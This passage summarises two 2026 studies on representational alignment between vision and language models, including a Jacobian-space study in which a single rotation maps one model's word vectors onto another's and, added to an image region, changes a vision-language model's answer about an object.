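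*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) finds that the trend with capability continues in newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that similarity scores between vision and language models remain well below an upper reference, the similarity between models of the same type.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares directions that affect a model's output, rather than its states. For every word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's word vectors onto another's. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so this is evidence of global agreement, though about words and not about pictures and captions. The study also tested the match by taking a word's vector from a text-only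 model, rotating it and adding it to part of an image in a vision-language model, which then changed its answer about which object was there.
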